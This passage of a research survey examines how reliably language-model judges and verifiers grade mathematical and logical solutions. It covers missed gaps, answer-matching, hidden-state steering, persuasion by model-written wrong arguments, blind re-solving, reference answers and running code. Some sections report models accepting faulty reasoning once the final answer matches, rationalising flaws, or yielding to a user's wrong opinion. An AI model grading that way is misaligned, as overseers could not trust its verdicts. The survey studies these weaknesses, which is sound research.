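Judges have more trouble noticing what is missing. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from the same solutions and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4, where 3 means that most of the relevant steps are there. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the three judges still gave average ratings of 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave 2.95 when it saw only the shortened solution, but 2.17 when it also saw the original and a list of the deleted steps. The model and rating scale were the same, so the difference comes from knowing what was missing.

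*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of language-model judges missing a gap in a solution. Each of its 900 problems consists of rules and facts in plain English, and a solution must cite the ones that each step uses. One problem contained a rule, Rule 5, of the form "if A and B, then C". A solution by the model QwQ-32B cited A and B and concluded C, but never cited Rule 5. C does not follow from A and B alone. After a language model translated the step into formal logic, the automated theorem prover Prover9 rejected it. The language-model judges accepted the step, and Wu and colleagues infer that the judges had supplied the missing rule themselves.

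In this example, the problem included Rule 5, so C was true and a lenient grader might forgive the omission. Filling in missing steps is more dangerous when no such rule exists. Wu and colleagues found that models tend to invent intermediate claims or make unjustified leaps when they cannot find a valid route to a conclusion, and a judge that fills gaps may invent the missing support for them.

A judge can also reject a valid step. Another solution concluded that there was no infection because one of two conditions had to hold and each ruled out an infection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected this step, apparently because it combined several inferences. The theorem prover Prover9 confirmed that the step was valid.

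Wu and colleagues compared each method's verdicts with those of human annotators. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged whole proofs, it agreed with the annotators 71.5% of the time, even with reference solutions. When the same model only translated the steps and Prover9 checked them, agreement rose to 95.2% without reference solutions. Two stronger judges, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning version, reached about 84%. The 71.5% and 95.2% results are fairly comparable because they come from the same model, but only the
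second method had a prover. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, and agreement rates don't separate wrongful acceptances from wrongful rejections. The results therefore show that judging was less reliable, but not how often judges fill gaps.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A verifier sometimes responds to the final answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models mathematics solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. The solutions relied on a premise missing from the question, had their steps in random order, lacked an essential step or used circular reasoning. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

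Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. When grading solutions, GPT-5 detected the flaw in 51.6% of cases, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected it in 83.4%. On control solutions, where both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, every model scored at least 97.4%. A group of 195 people detected 74.5% of the flaws, though they graded only the easier, grade-school problems. Missing steps were the hardest flaw for the models to detect, and people did little better than chance on those.

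Sun and colleagues found that the models often solved the problem first, confirmed that their answer matched the solution's, and then missed the flaw or justified it. A second language model classified this behaviour, and its labels agreed with a human check in 74 of 100 cases. To test the cause directly, the researchers replaced the internal representation of the correct final answer with that of a wrong one in four open models. A substantial share of the verdicts flipped, although the solution's reasoning was unchanged.

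One solution invoked an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to explain why a boy with 60 vehicles, and twice as many cars as trucks, has 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. According to the summary of its reasoning, it worked out t + 2t = 60, got t = 20, and called the grand terminology unnecessary. The jargon hadn't impressed it, but the correct answer had. (The solution did mention that 20 and its double make 60, so full marks are debatable rather than absurd.)

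Like blind re-solving, this kind of grading checks the answer but not the steps. Process reward models showed similar failures, even though developers train them specifically to judge steps.

### Is the verdict settled before the check is written?

Zhou and colleagues, who published the bandage example, looked at the mistakes Qwen3-8B makes when it writes out a check of each step. In two of the four cases they print, the verifier wrongly accepts a faulty step, repeating it instead of recalculating it. One faulty step is x + 44, and the other is an expansion that ends in a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0, where the middle coefficient should be −197.

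In both wrongful rejections, the verifier treats a minor point as an error. It rejects a correct calculation of the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle on the grounds that the diagram doesn't make clear which side is which. It also rejects the step x² = (2.8284)² = 8 for using a rounded decimal, while accepting that the result is correct. The second objection is partly justified, since 2.8284² is about 7.9998, but x was exactly √8 and the answer was right.

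Zhou and colleagues suspected that the verifier leans towards a verdict on a step before it writes its paragraph about that step. They looked for signs of this in the hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes internally at each point in the text.

1. They took 500 solutions with a known error and had the verifier check each one 16 times.
2. They kept the solutions whose error the verifier caught at least once and missed entirely at least once.
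3. They recorded the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the verifier discussed the faulty step. They averaged these states separately for the checks that caught the error and the checks that missed it.
4. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, *d*, that points from acceptance to rejection.

Because both averages come from the same solutions, *d* should mostly reflect the verdict and not the difficulty of the problem. When the verifier checked new solutions, Zhou and colleagues pushed its hidden state *h* in this direction at every paragraph break and then restored its original length:

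$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h+\alpha d}{\lVert h+\alpha d\rVert}$$

Here α sets the strength of the push. On ProcessBench's MATH problems, the best setting reduced wrongful acceptances by 33.3%. A second direction, built the same way from correct solutions, reduced wrongful rejections by 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of the model's 36. Pushing every check towards strictness also made the verifier reject more correct solutions, so Zhou and colleagues added a small classifier that first estimates whether a solution is right and then chooses the direction.

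The experiment shows that the verifier leans toward a verdict before it writes the checking paragraph, and that this leaning influences what it writes. A written check can therefore partly result from the verdict it appears to support. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the verifier checked the solution before writing, since it may have compared the numbers internally while reading.

Steering changed both the working and the verdict. When steered towards strictness, Qwen3-8B recalculated the bandage step correctly and expanded the other equation from scratch. So *d* may control how carefully the model checks as well as which verdict it favours. Even at the best setting, two thirds of the wrongful acceptances remained. Four printed cases from one small model are not enough to estimate how often written checks are empty.

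Changing the verifier's instructions also had some effect. A prompt telling the verifier to be as critical as possible, and to use verification, recalculation or reflection, raised the share of errors that Qwen3-8B located from 55.2% to 60.6%, averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench. The model also accepted slightly more correct solutions. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same prompt raised located errors only from 12.0% to 16.0% and cut accepted correct solutions from 85.5% to 60.5%, so the smaller model had mostly become harsher. Because the prompt told the verifier both to be critical and to recalculate, the larger model's gain can't be attributed to recalculation alone.

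### Wrong arguments written by another model

If models find some texts more convincing than others, they might be most convinced by texts that other models write. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, provide some evidence from 20 counterintuitive probability problems. They tested eight models, each with and without extended reasoning, and ran every problem four times. Average accuracy without any hint was 59%.

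They then added a user's opinion to each problem, suggesting a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to each model's earlier result when the opinion gave only a wrong answer, and by 7% when it included a fallacious argument written by the researchers. It fell by 34% when the opinion was a wrong solution that one of the models had produced earlier, which would take a model from 59% to about 39%. Every configuration did worse, and extended reasoning did not clearly help.

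Avena and colleagues suggest that arguments written by models persuade other models because they have the form and style of correct answers. But the wrong answers also differed. For each model-written argument, the researchers used a mistake from the best-performing model among those that had failed the problem, and a mistake made by a strong model may mislead other models regardless of wording. In some cases, the model under test would have received its own earlier error. A cleaner experiment would keep the wrong answer and the fallacy the same and change only the writing style.

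The models were also solving problems rather than grading solutions, and a tendency to agree with the user may have affected the results. The study still gives reason for caution about verifiers, which usually read arguments written by models. It also gives some support for hiding the candidate's argument from the verifier, as blind re-solving does.

### Reading still beats guessing

All of these faults leave room for verifiers to be useful. ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step, if any, shows that many are. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, the score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, *p* on wrong solutions and *q* on correct ones:

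$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

A verifier that always reports no error has *p* = 0 and scores 0. On solutions with seven steps, random guessing would score at most about 15 out of 100 on average, reached by reporting no error 27% of the time and otherwise picking a step at random.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) includes a table of results, though many of the models in it date from 2024. The selection below gives the overall score and the two accuracies on Omni-MATH, the part with olympiad-level problems.

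| Verifier | Writes reasoning first | Overall score | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Yes | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| GPRM-14B | Yes | 75.8 | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | No | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Yes | 45.5 | 19.0% | 96.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | No | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |

The two models that write no reasoning are the best test of reading alone. Math-Shepherd scores about twice as much as the random guesser, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K nearly four times as much. They must be using information about correctness, whether by recognizing familiar errors, comparing numbers or calculating internally. o1-mini's high score is weaker evidence for reading, because a reasoning model can recalculate steps as it goes. Writing reasoning first does not guarantee that a model will find errors.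 On Omni-MATH, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote reasoning first and accepted nearly every correct solution, but located only 19% of the errors.

A verifier's judgment also depends on how much of the solution it can see. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, showing a verifier the later steps when it judged an earlier one reduced the share of errors it placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. Much of the improvement came because the verifier stopped flagging detours that later proved useful.

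Verifiers beat guessing by less on harder problems. On Hard2Verify, which contains solutions to problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning located 18.0% of errors and Llama-3.3-70B located 4.4%. The two models accepted 78.6% and 88.1% of correct solutions, respectively, so their main weakness was missing errors.

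## Does solving the problem first make a language-model judge more accurate?

A judge that reads a solution may be swayed by the solution's argument. One remedy, which researchers have tried since 2023, is to have the judge solve the problem itself, without external tools, before it grades. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the judge can solve the problem.

### Early attempts

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noticed that GPT-4 misgraded answers to elementary math questions that it could solve when asked separately. They tried two remedies on ten math questions from MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions for testing chatbots. GPT-4 compared two weak models' answers to each question twice, once in each order, which made 20 judgments. A judgment failed if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

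With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times. When prompted to answer the question before grading, it failed 6 times. It failed 3 times when it answered the question in a separate call, without seeing the candidates, and then graded them with its own answer as the reference.

In the 6-failure version, the prompt already contained the candidates' answers when GPT-4 began to solve the problem, and Zheng and colleagues found that it often repeated their mistakes exactly. That is a good reason to have it solve the problem in a separate call, although the difference between 6 failures and 3 on ten questions could be due to chance. The drop from 14 to 3 is much less likely to be due to chance. The test counted only wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, so a judge that rejected everything would have had no failures. The result therefore doesn't show how GPT-4 judged correct answers.

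Some benchmarks later made solving first a routine step. In Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge must write its own answer before judging the candidate answers, according to the prompt reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

A related idea came from research on trained verifiers, which until then had usually returned only a score. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues treated verification as predicting the next word. The model is given a problem and a solution, is asked whether the answer is correct, and continues with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Because the output is text, the model can also write out a check before it answers, though this takes more computation. According to Zhou and colleagues in *Variation in Verification*, generative verifiers were better than score-only verifiers at picking the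 best of several solutions.

A judge can reason before giving a verdict without first solving the problem. For example, Zhou and colleagues print a version of the grading prompt from *Generative Verifiers* that instructs the model to act as a math teacher and check the solution step by step, but doesn't instruct it to work out the answer.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge's own answer is a good reference only if it is correct. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters. The researchers took the math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and added 160 new questions on business and finance, with solutions written by human experts. Six models answered the questions, and analysts with finance degrees labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with an answer they had written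 themselves, or with the human-written solution. The paper reports the results separately for questions the judge had earlier answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

They measured agreement between judge and analysts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If *o* is the observed share of agreement and *e* the share that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

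A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives results for choosing the correct answer from a pair in which exactly one was correct.

| Judge | Judge had been right: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Judge had been wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
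| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Seeing its own answer made every judge more accurate on questions it could answer correctly. It helped none of them on questions they couldn't, and seems to have made most of them less accurate, though the margins of error are wide. On those questions, GPT-4o still had some ability to judge the two answers without a reference, and giving it its own wrong answer removed about half of that ability.

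The human-written answers rule out one alternative explanation. Questions that a judge gets wrong are harder, and answers to them might simply be harder to grade. But with a human reference, GPT-4o reached 0.83 on those same questions. What it had lacked was the answer. (The analysts had seen the same human solutions, which may raise the agreement a little.)

If the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa can be converted into the share of correct choices. Giving GPT-4o its own answer raised that share from 89% to 93% on questions it could answer and lowered it from 65% to 58% on the others. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so if every question had the same number of pairs, its overall share of correct choices would be about 81% without its own answer and 82% with it. A reader who saw only these totals could conclude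 that solving first makes no difference, even though it helped on the questions GPT-4o could answer and hurt on the others.

The results were less clear when the judges graded one answer at a time. Writing their own reference first changed kappa by between −0.07 and +0.06 on questions they could answer, and by between −0.04 and +0.13 on the rest. Most of these changes are within the margins of error. A human reference again helped far more. For example, it raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions the model had answered wrongly.

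These comparisons probably understate how much solving the problem first helps, because even a judge without a reference may have solved it. Every judge could reason in writing before each of its five verdicts, and the majority verdict counted.

Using a judge's own answer as the reference has another drawback when the judge grades its own work. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than those of other models, and the gap was especially large when the judge had written the reference itself or had none. This would happen if the judge made the same mistake in the reference as in the answer it was grading.

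### Reasoning without an instruction to solve

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, but of a different question, whether extended reasoning of any kind makes a judge more accurate. The Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a "thinking" mode, in which they write extended reasoning first. The study switched the mode while keeping the model and prompt the same. The judges chose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, and saw each pair in both orders. The results below are for the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters.

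| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation on reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Several direct verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Direct verdict with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.6 |
| Direct verdict with a grading rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
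| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 2.5 |

Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. On the reasoning pairs, combining several direct verdicts used more computation than thinking did, but raised accuracy by less than one point, compared with 19 points for thinking.

The thinking judge may have solved the problems itself, which would fit the large gain on reasoning pairs and the tiny one on ordinary chat, but nobody checked what the model did while it was thinking. Accuracy also rose by almost 19 points on the hard chat pairs, many of which differ subtly in quality and have no single answer to derive, so thinking must help in other ways too.

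The reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, yet they helped less on reasoning pairs than the small judge's own thinking did. A judge that has a reference must still compare it with two long responses, which takes some reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, could not do this without thinking. It scored about 50% on reasoning pairs with or without a reference, which is no better than guessing, but 70% when it could think.

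Jayarao and colleagues write that thinking consistently makes the most difference on hard chat, but their figures show a larger gain on reasoning for all three models. The smallest model gained 19 points on reasoning and 2 on hard chat.

### When blind re-solving beats reading

The answer a judge writes for itself can help or hurt, and a small calculation shows what decides between the two. It concerns the purest form of blind re-solving, in which the verifier never sees the candidate and accepts it only if the final answers match. Call the re-solver's true acceptance rate *r* (the chance that it solves the problem when the candidate is right) and its false acceptance rate *s* (the chance that it repeats the candidate's wrong answer). With *a* as the solver's accuracy, dividing the top and bottom of the precision formula by *ar* gives

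$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{s}{r}}$$

For a verifier that reads, *t* and *f* take the place of *r* and *s*. Both verifiers face the same candidates, so *a* drops out of the comparison, and re-solving has the higher precision exactly when

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{t}{f}$$

A re-solver that often gets the problems wrong can therefore still be the more precise of the two, as long as it rarely repeats the candidate's mistakes. The next table illustrates this with invented rates, assuming half of the candidates are correct.

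| Verifier | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Precision | Share of verdicts that are right | Share of rejected candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Weak re-solver, few shared errors | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Weak re-solver, more shared errors | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Strong re-solver, more shared errors | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

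The weak re-solver in the second row fails on 70% of the problems that the solver got right. Its precision is still 0.86, against the reader's 0.69, because two independent attempts seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. But only 63% of its verdicts are right, because it rejects most of the correct solutions. Its rejections are weak evidence of an error, since 42% of the candidates it rejects are correct, compared with 50% of all candidates. The reader's rejections are much more reliable.

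Raising *s* from 0.05 to 0.20 removes the advantage, and the re-solver then also has lower precision. The break-even point for *r* = 0.3 is *s* = 0.13.

For the share of right verdicts, the mix of candidates matters too. Re-solving wins when the additional wrong candidates it rejects outnumber the additional correct ones it loses:

$$(1-a)(f-s) > a\,(t-r)$$

With the rates in the first two rows, this happens when fewer than 37% of the candidates are correct. If 20% are correct, the re-solver's verdicts are right 82% of the time and the reader's 66%.

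A judge that solves the problem and then reads the candidate solution has two kinds of evidence, and its performance depends on how it combines them. Suppose that the reader and the re-solver in the first two rows err independently. A judge that accepts a candidate when either its own answer or its reading supports it has a precision of 0.68, slightly below reading alone. A judge that requires both has a precision of 0.93 but accepts only 27% of the correct solutions. Most prompts leave the choice between these rules to the model. In practice, the errors won't be independent, since the same model does both jobs.

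### Hard problems and strong solvers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues measured how verifiers' acceptance rates change with problem difficulty. They had their 15 models attempt each problem 64 times and used the average success rate to measure its difficulty. Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend.

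When a problem is hard, a judge can get it wrong and then reject a correct solution, as GPT-4o did in one example. Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colored balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The candidate solution correctly gave the chance that the bags end up with the same contents as 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag then have the color Alice moved. GPT-4o also counted six balls and two favorable ones, but then it wrote that Bob had to return one specific ball and gave the answer as 1/5, even though one ball in six would be 1/6. It rejected the solution because the answers differed.

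This is the low-*r* case. GPT-4o could see the solution when it worked out an answer, but it still relied on its own bad derivation instead of the good one it was given.

Having few answer options lowers the verifier's accuracy further, because it raises *s*. On the hardest logic and science questions, many of them multiple-choice, some verifiers did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the verifier solves the question and compares answers. If so, a verifier that always fails on a three-option question rejects every correct candidate. When the candidate is also wrong, the verifier picks from the same two wrong options, so it accepts the candidate about half the time and rejects it the other half. Averaging its scores of 0 on correct candidates and 0.5 on wrong ones gives 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. With ten options, a verifier that always picks a wrong answer at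 random would match a wrong candidate only one time in nine, and its average would be 0.44. Accidental matches are even rarer in calculations with free-form answers.

The link between solving well and judging well is clearest on problems of medium difficulty and weaker on very easy and very hard ones. On one group of hard math problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored around 0.7 as judges, averaged across correct and wrong candidates. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their scores as judges differed by about 0.1. So a judge that can solve a problem doesn't necessarily use that ability when it grades.

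In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (probability 25/36) or both pick 2 (probability 1/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. The small model Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added the probabilities of all of them, including those with odd sums, and got 1. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 itself and rejected the solution.

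GPT-4o's solution to the same problem overlooked the case where both people pick 2 and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the solution and repeated its faulty claim that both numbers must be odd. A clumsy solution had prompted Qwen to derive the right answer, but GPT-4o's coherent one did not. If Qwen had solved the problem before seeing GPT-4o's solution, it would probably have detected that the answers differed.

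Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a language model to classify errors in a large sample of wrong solutions. Stronger solvers made fewer contradictions, arithmetic slips and other surface errors. This helps explain why Qwen2.5-72B caught so few of Qwen3-32B's wrong math solutions (*f* = 0.83). Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its *t*/*f* would be only 1.2, so a blind re-solver would be more precise if its *r*/*s* were just over 1.2. For solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, where *f* was 0.32, *r*/*s* would have to exceed 3.1 under the same assumption.

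By this reasoning, re-solving helps most when the solver is strong and its errors look plausible. This assumes that *s* stays low, but a similar verifier may make the same mistakes as a strong solver. Zhou and colleagues did not measure *s*.

They tried a prompt that told the verifier to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution when grading. Qwen2.5-72B, as the verifier, still accepted correct solutions more often on easy problems and still had more trouble catching strong solvers' errors. However, the prompt showed the candidate's solution alongside the instruction to solve, as in Zheng and colleagues' 6-failure version. The results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the verifier solved the problem separately, without seeing the candidate's solution.

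### When the reference answer is wrong

If judges do best with a correct reference, errors in the references matter. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for math and reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign in the area formula, got 0 and wrote that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, and the points are not on a line because the first and third lie on y = x and the second does not.

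These references came from solving the problems first. A judge that trusted this one would have rejected every correct answer to the question, and Zheng and colleagues would not have counted those rejections as failures, because they counted only wrong answers that the judge accepted.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges wrong references on purpose. The judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. A reference taken at random from elsewhere did not have this effect, presumably because the judges recognized it as irrelevant. A slightly wrong reference can therefore be worse than none. GPT-4o's answers, once people had confirmed them, worked about as well as human-written references, so having people check a model's answers may be enough. Checking is also usually less work than writing solutions from scratch.

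Some judges in this experiment noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied such overruling in *Judging Against the Reference*, using 13 judges and factual questions. They replaced the true reference with a false one and wrote two candidate answers, one agreeing with each reference. The judges had to grade each candidate strictly against the reference they were given, so accuracy here means how often their grades followed that reference. The results below are for science questions in which the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as one person's name in place of another's.

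| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to that, and Lee and colleagues found that the most common failure was rejecting a candidate that agreed with the false reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the false reference was the answer the judge already believed. This suggests that the judges understood the task but were relying on their own answers, even though the instructions gave them another one to use.

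Lee and colleagues describe all the judges as vulnerable, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Thinking also made Qwen3-30B far more obedient. Prompting other judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

In this experiment, overruling the reference was a fault because the task was to compare two answers. If the aim is to find out whether a candidate is true, the judge should overrule a false reference, and one that follows references as closely as GPT-5 will carry the error into its verdict. A single verdict can't serve both purposes. It is safer to have the judge solve the problem without seeing the reference, then send any disagreement between the two answers to a person before grading begins.

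A reference can also be right but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined answers to trivia and search questions, each graded against a list of accepted answers. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them, which led to an estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, but only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A match with the list was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was weak evidence that it was wrong, as with the weak re-solver. The re-solver produces mismatches when it fails to find the right answer, whereas the list produces them when it omits a correct answer or is out of date.

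Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, around this asymmetry. It normally accepts a match. After a mismatch, it consults a short note of facts that a model has gathered from Wikipedia using only the question, so the candidate's answer cannot influence the search. If the note doesn't settle the question, the mismatched answer gets a score based on the judge's own knowledge: 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect".

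On new answers, the best ordinary judge, which saw only the list, gave correct answers an average score of 0.80 out of 1, while FactForm gave them 0.92. But FactForm also gave wrong answers an average of 0.07, compared with the ordinary judge's 0.03, so part of the improvement came from more lenient scoring.

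## Does running code improve the checking of calculations?

A judge's own solution helps only when it is right, and judges sometimes get the arithmetic wrong. A program can do the arithmetic instead. VeryTrace ran calculations automatically, but in most recent systems the language model chooses what to run, reads the output and then gives its verdict. These verifiers usually beat the ones their developers compare them with, but much of the advantage comes from the longer reasoning and extra training that accompany the code.

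### One check from start to finish

*AgentV-RL* gives a complete example. The task is to find a + b, given that (3t² + 5t + a)(4t² + bt − 2) equals 12t⁴ + 26t³ − 8t² − 16t + 6. The candidate solution expands the product, matches coefficients, and gets a = −3 and b = 11/2, so a + b = 5/2. The verifier starts from that answer and works back to what it depends on.

1. The claim: in the candidate's expansion, the coefficient of t² is 4a + 5b − 10 and the coefficient of t is −2a − 4b + 10. The verifier expands the product by hand and gets 4a + 5b − 6 and ab − 10 instead.
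2. The program: the verifier writes four lines of Python that declare t, a and b as symbols and ask the algebra library SymPy to expand the product.
3. The output: SymPy returns an expansion that agrees with the verifier's.
4. The verdict: two of the candidate's coefficients are wrong. The verifier also puts b = 11/2 into 3b + 20 = 26, the condition for t³, and gets 36.5. It rejects the solution.

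The verdict is correct, since b is 2 and a + b is −1. But the program only confirmed what the verifier had already found by hand. Testing b didn't require a program either, because 3b + 20 = 26 was one of the candidate's own equations. (The verifier also missed that the equation the candidate used to find b actually gives b = 8.) So when a verifier with an interpreter catches an error, it may not have needed the interpreter to do so.

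### What exact arithmetic adds

The benefit is clearest in very small models. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters check calculations involving several three-digit numbers. As the calculations grew longer, the smaller model's accuracy fell sharply while the larger model's stayed stable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop.

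Kang and colleagues argue that small verifiers need tools because they would otherwise have to memorize arithmetic facts. Their proof treats addition as a table that a model learns entry by entry. A model that has learned to carry digits doesn't need this table, which may be why the larger verifier worked adequately without code.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, separated the effect of running a program from that of writing one. Their verifier, a different model from the GPRM described earlier, has 7 billion parameters. It checks each step by analyzing it in words, writing a program and reading the output. The table shows how its average ProcessBench score changed when they left out some of these stages. The last three rows come from one model, and the others from models trained without written analysis. Wherever the verifier writes something before giving its verdict, the score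 combines eight checks.

| What the verifier does before its verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Writes code but doesn't run it | 64.2 |
| Writes code and runs it | 69.6 |
| Reasons in words | 79.3 |
| Reasons in words and writes code but doesn't run it | 79.9 |
| Reasons in words, writes code and runs it | 80.5 |

Running the code adds 5.4 points for a verifier that cannot reason in words and 0.6 for one that can. Even the 5.4 may be too high, because the model had learned to expect an output and may have done worse than usual without one. A verifier that reasons in words apparently gets most of these calculations right without running the code. It gained nothing from execution on the grade-school problems and 1.3 points on Omni-MATH.

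Code can also change a correct verdict into a wrong one. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) applies the same method to questions about tables, where a step may have to find and add up many entries. In a sample of 60 steps on which the versions with and without code disagreed, the version with code was right on 43 and wrong on 17, so code helped overall but made more than a quarter of these verdicts worse.

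The effect of running code also depends on the subject and difficulty of the problem. In T1, a small model turns a candidate solution's reasoning into a program, runs it, and discards the candidate if the program's result differs from the candidate's. A reward model then ranks the remaining candidates. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 problems from MATH, this filter helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, but it lowered accuracy in geometry. It also helped on problems of medium difficulty and lowered accuracy on the hardest. In geometry, writing the right program is probably harder than doing the arithmetic, because a problem often needs coordinates or a correct picture of the figure before there is anything to calculate.

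### More computation

Extra computation can improve checking more than running code does. With every stage switched on, GenPRM scored 75.2 from a single check and 80.5 from eight checks combined. This 5.3-point gain was almost nine times the gain from running code.

The main comparison in *AgentV-RL* changes several things at once. The baseline, Qwen3-4B, reads the solution once and is prompted not to re-solve the problem. The full system has extra training, plans its checks, goes through the solution once forward and once backward, and can run Python. It writes an average of 8,349 tokens (word fragments) per solution, versus the baseline's 2,560. Each verifier picked the best of 128 solutions to each problem, and the table shows how often its choice was correct.

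| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| Full system without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| Full system with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Running Python accounts for 1.6 of the 6.6 points gained on MATH500 and 2.3 of the 5.5 gained on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese college-entrance problems. With 64 solutions to choose from, it added only 0.2 points on MATH500, which is a single problem, and 0.5 on Gaokao2023. The rest of the gain comes from some mixture of training, extra text and the freedom to re-derive results, which the baseline's prompt did not allow. Training seems to matter a lot, since an untrained version of the system beat the baseline by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023.

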